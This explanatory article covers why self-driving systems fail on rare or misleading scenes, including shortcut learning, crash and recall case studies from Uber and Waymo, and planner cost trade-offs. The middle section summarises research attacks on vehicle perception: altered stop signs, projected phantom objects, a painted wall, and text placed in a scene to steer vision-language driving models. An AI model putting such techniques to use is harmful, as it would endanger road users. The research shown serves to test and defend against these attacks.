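| What the model received | NAVSIM score | Bench2Drive success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Camera images, own motion and route | 93.7 | 30.5% |
| Earlier drives, own motion and route | 91.1 | 9.5% |
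| Own motion and route only | 72.9 | 2.4% |

On NAVSIM, the model without a view of the traffic did almost as well as the one with cameras. It stopped at some red lights. In most of those cases, the recorded driver was already braking when the test began, so the model could tell from the car's deceleration that it should stop. It also drove more cautiously where traffic was usually dense, which helped it avoid collisions during the short test. On Bench2Drive, every route starts with the car standing still, so the model can't use its motion as a clue at first, and it succeeded on only 21 of 220 routes.

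The camera version did no worse in Pittsburgh when the team retrained it without any data from that city, so the models had probably not just memorised the test streets.

The experiment mainly exposes a weakness in the NAVSIM test. It does not show that the camera version ignores its cameras. But training data made of similar clips contains the same shortcut. Once a human driver starts braking for a school bus, the car's falling speed predicts the next second of driving about as well as the bus's red lamps do.

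### Causal confusion in models that imitate drivers

In a closely related fault called causal confusion, a model mistakes something that accompanies the driver's action for its cause. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A model whose camera view includes the dashboard can learn to brake when the light is on. The light predicts braking in recordings, but when the model is driving, the light stays off until the model brakes, so it can't prompt the model to brake. If the engineers cover the dashboard, the model has to rely on cues such as a pedestrian in the road.

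De Haan and colleagues cited another team's driving experiment, set in the realistic streets of the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Two networks of identical design learned to drive from overhead images, and one also received the car's recent path. That network was better at predicting human driving it had not seen in training. When it drove by itself, however, it covered only 54% of the other network's distance and had nearly twice as many collisions. The margins of error on the collision figures are wide, but the extra information clearly did not help. Recent movements are a good guide to what a human driver does next, but a model that relies on them can repeat its own mistakes when it drives.

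In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) described what they called the inertia problem. They trained models on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of simulated driving. In the recordings, a car that was standing still was nearly always still stationary a moment later, and the models learned to treat low speed as a cue not to accelerate. On test drives, they sometimes stopped and didn't move again before time ran out. These failures became more common with more training data, and the best overall results mostly came from 10 hours. Training the network to also predict the car's speed from the image reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

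At a school bus, this kind of inertia could look like correct behaviour. A model might stop correctly but then wait only because it was already stationary, regardless of the bus's lamps. Anything that got the car moving again would then end the wait, even if the lamps were still flashing.

Researchers disagree about whether more data fixes such faults. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) argues that models trained on millions of hours from large fleets respond properly to construction zones, emergency vehicles and unusual pedestrians without being programmed to. Codevilla and colleagues' result is weak evidence against this, because all their training data came from one simulated town with 2.9 kilometres of road, so most of their 100 hours must have been repetition.

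*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) makes a stronger objection, arguing that if a model can reproduce the driver's action by copying one of its inputs, copying solves its training task exactly, and no amount of data will change that. The two positions are partly compatible, because a larger fleet gives the model more examples of rare sights such as school bus stop arms, but the car's speed still predicts its speed a moment later in every extra hour of driving.

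### How human drivers compare

People also miss hazards more often when hazards are rare. In *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022) showed licensed drivers dashcam clips lasting a third of a second. After each clip, the driver pressed a key to report whether it contained a hazard that would need an immediate response, such as a braking car or an animal in the road. Each driver did one session with common hazards and another with rare ones. In the first four experiments, 50% of the clips in the common session contained a hazard (220 of 440), compared with 4% in the rare session (20 of 500). Each of these experiments had 16 participants, and the fifth had 32.

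| Experiment | Missed when common | Missed when rare |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback after every answer | 18.2% | 39.7% |
| No feedback on individual answers | 23.6% | 26.6% |
| Feedback only after a missed hazard | 16.1% | 25.6% |
| Feedback, with a chance to correct each answer first | 18.0% | 34.1% |
| Feedback, with hazards in 10% or 1% of clips | 36.6% | 56.9% |

The difference in the second row is small enough to be due to chance. The fourth experiment tested whether people were pressing the wrong key out of habit, but this explained little of the effect. In the fifth, the researchers told half the participants about the effect and asked them to guard against it, but this made no significant difference. The 56.9% figure is rough because each person saw only five hazards in that session.

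False alarms moved the other way. In the first experiment, people reported a hazard in 8.6% of safe clips when hazards were common and in 1.4% when they were rare. Psychologists separate two possible causes of such a change with the formulas

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

H is the share of hazards that the person reported, F is the share of safe clips that they wrongly reported as hazards, and z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well someone can tell hazards from safe scenes. The criterion, c, measures how much evidence they need before reporting a hazard. Rarity raised c from 0.24 to 0.99 but did not significantly change d′, so the drivers could still tell hazards from safe scenes but were more reluctant to report them.

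People missed rare hazards more often even when the hazards were very dangerous. In *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, Song and Wolfe (2024) combined these results with ratings of the same clips by 48 other drivers. For the most dangerous quarter of hazards, people who got feedback on every answer missed hazards at least twice as often at 4% prevalence as at 50%. The gap in miss rates was 12 percentage points for this quarter, compared with 32 for the mildest quarter. In *Safety in numbers*, Beanland, Lenné and Underwood (2014) varied how often buses and motorcycles appeared in a driving simulator, and drivers were slower to detect whichever was rare.

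The comparison between people and machines works well for the criterion, which is how much evidence is needed to report something. Like the people in the first experiment, a model trained with equal weights gets feedback on every example and needs more evidence before it reports something rare. Giving people feedback only on missed hazards is similar to giving the rare class a heavier weight in training, and people who received this feedback missed fewer rare hazards.

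The comparison with people is much weaker for sensitivity. Adults already know what a child or a moose looks like, so rarity in the experiment did not make hazards harder for them to recognise. A network trained on only 300 stop-arm frames may be unable to tell a stop arm from a red sign, and lowering its threshold would then mostly add false alarms. However, engineers can reset a model's threshold by changing a number, whereas warning people about the effect did little. A model whose weights stay fixed on the road also does not become less responsive after a quiet week, as a person might.

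### Finding, repeating and generating rare events

The most direct remedy for rarity is to search a fleet's recordings for more examples. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Waymo, describes a search through 6,391,012 miles of driving logs. Hand-written rules and a vision-language model reduced these to 6,888 miles, about 0.1%. Human reviewers kept roughly 30% of that, leaving 0.03% of the original, the same proportion as in the stop-arm example. The rules relied on labels from Waymo's own software, including its object detections. Hazards that the software never detected would therefore be harder to find, although examples of them are the most useful for training.

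*The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (2026) merged 14 driving datasets and looked for the rarest terms in their descriptions, which included police officers, ships and geese. Even the merged collection had too few rare scenes, so the researchers had to add more data. Counting terms this way helps find rare objects, but it would miss a common object, such as a pole, even when it stood in the car's path.

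Oversampling means repeating rare examples during training. Showing each of the 300 stop-arm frames ten times affects the total loss in the same way as giving each frame a weight of ten, and it creates the same trade-off between misses and false alarms. The model may also memorise those particular buses.

Generated images add variety to training data. *LTDA-Drive* (2025) replaced cars in street photographs with generated pedestrians and cyclists. This raised cyclists from 4.24% to 7.56% of the labelled objects in the well-known KITTI dataset.

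In *OpenLongTail*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) used video of real rare events. Much of this video shows only the view from one dashcam, but a self-driving model needs views from all round the car, so the team used a video generator to produce the five missing views. They then gave extra training to Alpamayo R1, a model that plans a path from camera images, and tested it in a simulator on work zones, cyclists, uncommon vehicles and complex intersections.

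Without extra training, Alpamayo R1 collided in 58.8% of the tests. Training on 10,000 randomly chosen stretches of driving cut this to 11.1%, and adding rare events cut it to zero, whether all the views were real or the generator had supplied the missing ones. Versions trained with rare clips from Waymo's dataset collided in 5.6% of tests. Judging by these percentages, there were probably only about 18 test scenes. If so, the rare events prevented only two collisions, and most of the improvement came from ordinary driving. The result is more convincing as evidence that generated views can replace real ones than as a measure of how much rare events help.

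Adding examples of rare events does not necessarily remove a shortcut, so researchers also change what the model receives or how it learns. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) describes several such methods. ChauffeurNet, an early Waymo model, randomly withheld the car's past motion during training so that the network could not depend on it. De Haan and colleagues trained one network to work with many combinations of inputs, then found out which inputs mattered by letting it drive or by consulting an expert. In their tests, this worked much better than withholding inputs at random.

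A newer system, RAD, is trained in 3D reconstructions of real streets and rewarded based on the results of its driving. Copying the car's previous movement therefore no longer earns a reward when it leads to a collision. Driving past a stopped school bus usually causes no collision, so the designers of such a system would have to include stopped buses in the simulation and add a separate penalty for passing them.

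## Signs, markings and road users in unexpected places

A model trained on recorded driving learns where things usually are as well as what they look like. Stop signs stand on posts at junctions, pedestrians keep to pavements and crossings, and pickup trucks travel in the direction they face. This context helps it identify objects that are distant, blurred or half hidden. But the system may misread or ignore a familiar object in an unusual place.

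In a well-known example from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), image-recognition software that identified cows in mountain pastures missed or mislabelled them on beaches. This is a form of shortcut learning, in this case relying on the background to recognise the animal.

### How context changes what a sign means

Bayes' rule gives an idea of how much context can matter. It can be written in terms of odds:

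odds after the image = odds before the image × likelihood ratio

Suppose a camera records a red octagon with the word STOP on it, and that this image is 1,000 times more likely when there is a stop sign the car must obey than when there isn't. (The numbers here are invented.) At a junction, the odds of a real sign might be 1 to 10 before the image and 100 to 1 after it. If the octagon is on the shirt of a pedestrian on the pavement, the odds might start at 1 to 1,000,000 and rise only to 1 to 1,000. The car should stop at the junction and ignore the shirt. A neural network doesn't do this calculation explicitly, but its input includes the surroundings as well as the octagon, and training favours a network that uses both.

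Stop signs on a truck headed to a building site are harder to rule out. They are real signs, with the right size, colour and reflective surface, so both the lidar and camera data match a stop sign. The best clue is that they move at the same speed as the truck, which the software can work out by tracking them over several frames, but this clue is lost when the truck parks.

A self-driving car can't learn to ignore every stop sign attached to a vehicle or held by a person, because school buses have stop signs on their stop arms and crossing guards hold them by hand. The system has to learn which vehicles and people display stop signs that it must obey. Vehicles carrying stop signs as cargo and buses with extended stop arms are both rare in recorded driving, so the system has few examples from which to learn the difference.

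Lidar helps a great deal in telling a life-size photograph of a person on the back of a van from a real person, because it measures a flat panel where a real person would have depth. The picture also stays in a fixed position on the van. A system that relies on cameras alone may brake unnecessarily for the picture. But a rule that treats anyone who overlaps with a van in the camera image as a picture would be dangerous, because a delivery driver unloading parcels can overlap with the van too.

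Old lane lines beside temporary ones are hard to interpret because both sets are real but only one applies. Road crews may grind off the old paint, but the scar can shine more brightly than the new line in low sun or rain. Germany paints temporary lines yellow to show that they override the white ones. American temporary lines usually have the same colours as permanent ones, so a driver has to work out the right path from cones, signs and the traffic ahead. A self-driving car's map may make this harder if it predates the roadworks, because it will match the old lines. Paint near the edge of a road can also have its own purpose, like the yellow striping beside the utility poles in a Phoenix alley where a Waymo car crashed in 2024.

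### What research on altered signs and projected images has shown

Security researchers have created misleading signs to test how easily recognition software fails. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues made small changes to a real stop sign that a passer-by might have taken for vandalism. Their classifier labelled it as a speed limit sign in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of video frames from a moving car. However, the team had full knowledge of the classifier, which only had to label the sign, not find it in a street scene.

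In *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues found that a Tesla and a driver-assistance device from Mobileye, a supplier to many carmakers, both responded to projected images as if they were real objects. An image shown for a fraction of a second on a digital billboard could also trigger a response. As a defence, the team proposed a set of small neural networks that check an object's lighting, surface, depth and surroundings. A road sign projected onto a tree trunk, for example, would fail the check of its surroundings.

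Altered signs affect commercial sign-recognition systems less than early laboratory results suggested, according to *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2025) by Wang, Xie and colleagues. Some known alterations worked every time against particular functions of particular cars, but most did not carry over from one system to another. One likely reason is that many commercial systems store a sign once they detect it and keep applying it until the car has passed it.

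This kind of memory makes it harder to hide a real sign from the system but easier to fool it with a false one. Suppose the system remembers any sign it detects once, and an alteration hides a stop sign in 90% of frames. Over 20 independent frames, the chance that the sign stays hidden in every frame is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. A false sign that fools the system in 10% of frames would succeed at least once in about 88% of approaches. The real figures would be less extreme because successive frames resemble one another. A system can also require several detections before it accepts a sign.

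Also in 2025, the engineer and YouTube presenter Mark Rober drove a Tesla using Autopilot towards a wall painted to look like the road ahead. The Tesla drove through it, while a car with lidar stopped. The video is poor evidence about Tesla's newer software, because it shows one staged scene and Rober used Autopilot rather than the more advanced Full Self-Driving. It does show why a second type of sensor helps, since a laser can measure the distance to a wall even when paint makes the wall look like open road.

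Newer designs that use vision-language models may have another weakness, because these models can read text. In *CHAI* (2025), Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues found that text placed in a scene could change the models' decisions. They tested research systems and a small robotic vehicle, not a commercial driverless taxi.

Maps and additional sensors reduce these effects. If a map lists a permanent stop sign at a junction, the car can use it to stop even when the cameras misread the sign. It can also treat a sign as suspect if the map shows none there. Lidar can show that a projected pedestrian is not a solid object. Neither helps much with a genuine sign that is new. For example, a ramp closure sign is meant to override the map, and a car that relied too heavily on its map would drive past it.

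### The pedestrian in Tempe

The best-documented case of a self-driving car misjudging a person is the death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a four-lane stretch of road at night, away from any crossing, when a test car from Uber's self-driving division hit her at 39 mph. The car had a lidar, eight radars, eleven cameras and a detailed map of its route. A human operator was on board to take over in an emergency.

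None of the sensors failed. They first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing how it classified her. The following sequence comes from NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's way |
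| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately along the next lane and standing still |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Directly in the car's way |

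Every time the label changed, the prediction software stopped using the object's earlier positions, which were the best evidence that Herzberg was crossing the road. A single position gives no speed or direction, so the software then relied on a "goal", meaning what an object of that type would normally do in that place. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the goal was to travel along the lane. An unknown object had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path.

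The software also assigned no goal to pedestrians who were away from a crossing. It could still predict that such a person would cross if it consistently labelled them as a pedestrian and measured their movement, but it never labelled Herzberg as a pedestrian. Its assumption that things in a traffic lane travel along the lane was more damaging.

There were clues that people might cross there. The wide central reservation had decorative brickwork that looked like a footpath, although signs directed pedestrians to the crossing 380 feet away. A count that June recorded 66 pedestrians in a day along that part of the road, but a concert nearby probably raised the number. The city later replaced the brickwork with rocks.

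A correct prediction 2.5 seconds before impact would have left the car time to stop. Judging by the speeds the NTSB published, the car was then about 48 metres from the point of impact. The software limited braking to 7 metres per second squared and limited how fast the braking could build up, but the car could still have stopped in about 42 metres. However, the software classified Herzberg at that point as a bicycle travelling along the next lane.

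The software did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact. It then held off braking for one second, which was meant to give it time to verify the hazard and the operator time to take over, but it did not warn the operator that the delay had begun. Uber told investigators that it had added the delay because it worried that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. By the end of the delay, a collision was unavoidable, and the system was designed not to brake hard just to make a crash less severe. The car instead sounded an alert and began to slow gently. Uber had also set the Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever the self-driving system was in control.

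The operator had been watching a television show on a phone. The NTSB named this distraction as the probable cause of the crash and Uber's poor safety management as a contributing factor. It concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. The software's errors explain why the car did not respond, but they only partly explain Herzberg's death.

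After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its label changed, and to brake as hard as its limits allowed even when it could not prevent a collision. Uber told the NTSB that the new software would have identified Herzberg correctly and begun controlled braking more than four seconds before the original impact, according to Fortune (2019). This is encouraging, but it is the company's own result for the crash it had most reason to fix, so it is little evidence of how the software would handle other pedestrians in unexpected places.

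### The pickup that faced the wrong way

On 11 December 2023 in Phoenix, a tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle. The tow truck was travelling straight ahead in the centre turn lane, and part of the pickup stuck out into the lane to its right. A Waymo car approaching from behind in that lane hit the pickup. The tow truck did not stop, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions happened at low relative speed and injured nobody.

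In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), Waymo said its software may have wrongly predicted the motion of a towed vehicle if the rearmost wheels were turned sharply, so that the vehicle stayed at an angle instead of following directly behind the tow truck. When a pickup is towed backwards, its rearmost wheels are the front wheels, which steer.

Waymo did not explain which assumption caused the error. Its software may have predicted that the pickup would go where its wheels or body pointed, or that it would swing into line behind the tow truck as a trailer normally does. Either prediction would be sensible for most vehicles, but here it would have been better to make the much simpler prediction that the pickup would keep moving in the same direction. The software in Tempe had discarded evidence of an object's movement, while Waymo's software in Phoenix may have had such evidence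 but given too much weight to what such vehicles usually do.

Waymo called the configuration "exceptionally rare", which is plausible. But every car in the fleet ran much the same software, so a second car could repeat the first one's mistake within minutes. Human drivers might also misjudge the pickup, but two drivers would not misjudge it in exactly the same way. Rarity is therefore an incomplete measure of risk when several cars from one fleet can meet the same situation on the same day.

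Waymo updated all 444 affected cars between 20 December 2023 and 12 January 2024, and decided in February that the problem required a recall report. The report describes the repair only as a new software release, so an outsider can't tell whether Waymo taught the system about this one arrangement of vehicles or made its predictions rely more on observed movement, which would also help with other odd loads.

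### Closed ramps and coned-off lanes

A freeway closure is another situation where the usual rules for a road no longer apply. The lane's markings are intact and the map shows it as open, but signs and cones mark it as closed. The closed lane may even look safer than the open ones because it has no traffic.

Waymo began offering freeway rides in November 2025, according to the newsletter EVwire. On 11 April 2026, one of its cars drove past a ramp closure sign in Phoenix and into a construction zone, and on 19 April five more cars did the same. Highway crews had planned these closures. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it identified and responded to closures. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, and on 8 June its safety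 board decided to recall 3,871 vehicles.

Waymo submitted the resulting filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), on 17 June and an updated version on 2 July. Both versions are public and give the same account of the defect and the events. Waymo wrote that a car might enter a construction zone at speed because it was "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", because it had not recognised the zone, or both. Waymo left the separate box for the cause empty in both versions.

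Failing to recognise the zone is a fault in perception. A car can detect every cone and still make this mistake, because it must also interpret how the cones are arranged. A row slanting across a lane means something different from the same cones stacked beside the road. Prioritising other hazards is a fault in how the car weighs hazards. It might recognise the closed lane but enter it anyway to avoid a vehicle drifting towards it, though this example is a guess because Waymo did not identify the other hazards.

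That description leaves it unclear how often each fault occurred. In its slightly more specific chronology, Waymo attributes the Phoenix events to cars that did not recognise the signs, and mentions the wrong priority only for the Bay Area. The distinction matters because each fault needs a different repair.

In the June version, Waymo promised only "software improvements" and new operating procedures. In the version NHTSA received in July, it described a repair for each fault. The cars would recognize construction zones better and give them higher priority relative to other hazards. They would also slow down when they detected that they might be in a construction zone, and respond better to emergency vehicles there. Slowing down on suspicion is a sensible compromise because slowing unnecessarily usually does less harm than stopping unnecessarily, although it carries some risk on a freeway.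 Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures better and to let remote staff give more help to a car that had entered one.

According to the July version, Waymo began installing the update on 16 June, a day before it filed a report that described the remedy as still to come. It began restoring freeway service on 25 June and finished updating its driverless cars by 29 June, but gave no test results.

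Waymo's cars entered closed lanes again in the autumn. The company recorded eight such events between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Citing the new filing, Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, reports that Waymo had updated its software on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, and that cones marked the lanes the three cars entered on 9 November as closed.

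By then California's Department of Motor Vehicles was examining a 5 November incident in which three cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The department barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways from 11 November, citing "recurring incursions" that had continued despite earlier corrective measures, according to Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026). Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets too. Its new recall covers 4,488 vehicles, including some with its newer, sixth-generation system, and the company is still working on the remedy.

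The April and May filing lists 13 cars that entered construction zones, and the autumn filing lists 11 closed-lane events, so the June update did not eliminate the problem. The counts don't show whether it reduced the failure rate, because the fleet had grown and Waymo has not published how many closures its cars encountered. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the autumn events.

### When police replace the usual signals

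California's ban also followed an incident on 6 November, when the highway patrol was running a traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. In a traffic break, patrol cars hold back the traffic behind them. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that a Waymo car tried to pass, and an officer swerved in front of it to make it slow down. Rivers adds that the car briefly drove onto the shoulder. Drivers can normally overtake a slow vehicle, but in a traffic break the patrol cars drive slowly to keep other vehicles behind them. A self-driving car can detect the patrol cars perfectly and still misunderstand what they are doing.

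An officer on foot can likewise override a junction's lights and signs. Waymo filed a separate recall in November after one of its cars had a collision at a junction where an officer was directing traffic. The car had followed the officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of them, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals. Waymo completed the software update for this fault on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

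A car similarly has to remember a school bus's flashing lamp between flashes, but the lamp follows a regular rhythm, so software can estimate when it should light up again. An officer's raised hand has no such rhythm, and the instruction stays in force while a passing lorry hides the officer. It may also stay in force if the officer turns away to deal with other traffic. The car has to keep obeying an order that its sensors cannot currently detect, and work out when the order has ended.

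## How the planner weighs poles, gates and children it cannot yet see

A planner can steer a car into an object even when perception has detected it and prediction has placed it correctly. The planner compares many candidate paths, commonly by giving each a number called a cost and picking the lowest. A simple version of the cost is

cost = (p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + … + pₙsₙ) + D + C + R

Here p₁ is the probability that the car will hit the first object if it follows the path, and s₁ is how severe that collision would be. D, C and R are penalties for delay, discomfort and breaking traffic rules. Real planners are more complicated, and a trained one may have no explicit formula like this, but it still has to make these trade-offs.

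A common definition of risk is probability times severity. *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the expected severity of an event such as a collision. Even a path that appears to miss an object carries some risk, because the car is never certain where the object is or where it will go. A planner that keeps risk low therefore leaves more room around objects whose position is uncertain and around those that would be worse to hit. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) rates harm to people on a scale from 0 to 1 and calculates a risk for every road user on every candidate path.

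Engineers can change the weights on these terms. In *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026), a language model resets each weight to a whole number from 0 to 10, based on the situation or a user's request.

### How one severity score can flip the choice

Suppose a driverless car has to pull over in an alley. It can pull over at once, on a path very close to a pole, or stop beyond the pole. In this example, which uses invented numbers, pulling over at once has a 50% chance of hitting the pole and other penalties of 1. Stopping beyond the pole has a 1% chance of hitting it and other penalties of 4, mostly for delay.

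| Severity score of the pole | Cost of pulling over at once | Cost of stopping beyond the pole | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 × 100 + 1 = 51 | 0.01 × 100 + 4 = 5 | Stop beyond the pole |
| 2 | 0.5 × 2 + 1 = 2 | 0.01 × 2 + 4 = 4.02 | Pull over at once |

The planner's choice changes at a severity score of about 6.1, where the two options have equal penalties. Below that, the planner accepts an even chance of hitting the pole to avoid a short delay. Better detection would not help at a severity score of 2, because pulling over at once would carry a penalty of only 3 even if the car were certain to hit the pole.

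Engineers can't solve this by giving every object a high score, because cars constantly meet things they can safely drive through or over, such as plastic bags and dead leaves. The planner would keep stopping for them unnecessarily. The score has to distinguish bags from poles, and if a pole's score is too low, the planner treats it like a bag even though the car detected it correctly.

### The utility pole in Phoenix

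On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo car on its way to a passenger drove down an alley in Phoenix lined on both sides with wooden utility poles. The poles stood level with the road, not on a kerb. The car pulled over and hit one at 8 mph (Wessling, 2024, *Waymo updates software after robotaxi drives into telephone pole*). The crash damaged the car but hurt nobody.

Waymo's resulting filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), lists four conditions that all had to hold for such a collision. The pole had to be within the road's boundaries, with no "hard road edge" on the map between it and the drivable surface. The perception system had to have given the pole a "low damage score". The pole had to be in the car's intended path, for instance during a pullover. There also had to be nothing else near the pole that the car would avoid.

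The damage score seems to correspond to s in the formula, though Waymo did not define it or explain why it was low. Because the score came from the perception system, the planner may have worked as designed but with a bad number. The fault therefore involves two of the stages, since the perception system had in effect set the pole's decision weight.

A dustbin beside the pole could have prevented the crash, because the car would have steered round the bin and missed the pole. Waymo's cars may have passed many poles safely for reasons unrelated to the poles.

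Waymo installed a software update in all 672 affected cars between 29 May and 3 June that improved their response to poles and similar permanent objects. It also updated its maps to add a hard road edge between such objects and the drivable surface, and every car was using the new map by 6 June. The edge presumably works like a kerb, which the planner will not steer the car across even if it rates the objects behind it as harmless.

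The map repair only helps cars avoid poles that Waymo has mapped. The software repair should also work for poles too new to be on the map, but Waymo did not disclose what it changed. It may have corrected the damage scores or made the planner avoid permanent objects regardless of their score. The second change would be more reliable.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety and emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, asked how a low damage score for utility poles could have got through peer review, simulation and road testing. Waymo's filing doesn't explain this, but the four conditions may partly explain it. Suppose that every pole had too low a score, but only one in 100 lacked a mapped edge, the car's path crossed such a pole on one pass in 200, and half of those poles had nothing else beside them. The car would then hit a pole about once in 40,000 passes, so a test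 programme that counted collisions could run for a long time without finding the fault.

Checking the damage scores directly would have been much quicker than road testing. Engineers could have listed the scores of a thousand known poles and noticed that some or all were too low. The rarity of the crash is therefore a better excuse for road tests missing the error than for reviews missing it. Koopman also thought the car could probably have driven down the middle of the same alley without trouble, which is a reason to test pullovers as thoroughly as ordinary driving. The recall covers software and maps going back to 17 March 2022, but that does not prove the low score was there from the start.

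### Chains and gates

In May 2025 Waymo recalled the software in 1,212 cars because its vehicles had hit chains, gates and similar barriers. According to the recall report, NHTSA had opened an investigation a year earlier and cited seven such collisions between December 2022 and April 2024. Waymo then reported nine more that happened between February and December 2024. None of the 16 collisions injured anyone.

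Waymo attributed the collisions to faults in either detection or response, but did not say how many each had caused. Both faults can produce the same result in the cost formula. If the software barely detects a chain and puts the chance of a collision at 2%, with a severity of 100, the risk is 2. If it detects the chain perfectly and puts the chance of a collision at 100%, but rates the severity at 2, the risk is also 2, and the car drives on in both cases.

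Chains are also hard to detect. A chain one centimetre thick spans about 0.03 degrees at 20 metres, so a lidar that measures every 0.1 degrees could miss most of it. Unlike the utility pole filing, which identified a wrong score, this filing doesn't give outsiders enough information to judge whether Waymo fixed the right thing.

Waymo wrote that it had already identified these collisions as a problem through its own safety process and was working on repairs when the investigation began. The final update came out on 7 November 2024 and reached the whole fleet by 26 December. Waymo said it had "significantly reduced the likelihood" of such collisions but gave no rate. The last of the 16 collisions happened on 11 December, during the rollout, and Waymo did not say whether that car had the update.

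### People hidden behind parked cars

The cost formula covers only objects the perception system has detected. A child hidden behind a parked van adds nothing to the cost, so the planner treats the gap in front of the van as empty road. To allow for the child, the system has to include in the formula people who might be there.

A planner can allow for a hidden person more easily if the car detected them before they were hidden. *BeyondSight* (Papais et al., 2026) shows a scene in which another vehicle completely hides a road user. SparseDrive, an existing driving model, stopped tracking the hidden road user and planned a path through where it was about to go. The paper's own model kept estimating the road user's position and left more room.

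The software can work out where a person or vehicle it has never detected could be hidden. Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova (2026) wrote *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* partly in response to three Waymo crashes in 2023 and 2024. In San Francisco, a city bus hid a car in one crash and a delivery truck hid a cyclist in another. In Phoenix, an SUV hid a vehicle turning left.

Their planner looks for the cheapest path on the assumption that nobody is hidden, but it considers only paths that leave the car a way to stop if somebody is. The team tested it in a simulated drive over the crest of a hill, where the visible stretch of road shrank from 50 metres to 15. The car was aiming for 15 metres per second (34 mph) and could brake at up to 5 metres per second squared. The distance it needs to stop is

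v² / 2a = 15² / (2 × 5) = 22.5 metres

At full speed, the car could not stop in time for a stationary vehicle just beyond the visible road. Nyberg and colleagues compared three versions of the planner.

| Planner | What the car did |
|---|---|
| No allowance for hidden vehicles | Kept close to its target speed and could not stop in time. |
| The same planner with a safety filter, which overrides dangerous paths | Drove normally for two seconds, then braked hard whether or not a vehicle was there. |
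| Planner that allows for hidden vehicles from the start | Slowed early and could stop in time without an emergency intervention. |

The safety filter prevented the collision, but braking hard when the road ahead is clear is unpleasant for passengers and could surprise the driver behind. When the road was clear, the filtered car also accelerated rapidly until the filter restricted it again. Slowing gently and early avoided both the hard braking and the rapid acceleration.

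The simulation had a single lane and assumed that the car detected everything in view perfectly. More importantly, the guarantee covers only hidden road users who obey traffic rules, and a child who runs out between parked cars may not. A child who emerged at 3 metres per second from a gap one metre to the side of the car's path would be in the path within a third of a second. Even if the car braked without delay at 7 metres per second squared, it could stop in that time only from about 5 mph or less. A car whose planner prepared for this at every gap would crawl along every street with parked cars.

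The planner therefore has to be selective about which hidden people it allows for. *What's Hidden Matters* (2026) ranks hidden road users in recorded scenes by how much their presence would change the car's plan. It uses a version of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are:

KL = Σ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)]

P(x) and Q(x) can stand for the probabilities of choosing path x with and without the hidden person. If a child's presence would raise the probability of braking from 5% to 95%, the divergence is about 2.65. It is zero for a pedestrian behind a garden wall, whose presence would not change the probabilities. The divergence measures how much a hidden person would affect the car's choice, but not how likely it is that anyone is there. The car needs clues to estimate that likelihood, such as a school, the time of day or a crossing guard.

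### The child in Santa Monica

All three of those clues were present in Santa Monica, California, at about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, when a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school. The car was empty, having just dropped off a passenger outside the school. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) describes a queue of five vehicles at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the fifth, went around to its front and hurried across the road behind a Chevrolet Suburban, a large SUV. The Waymo, which was travelling at 17 mph, braked but hit her near its front-right headlight. She reported minor injuries.

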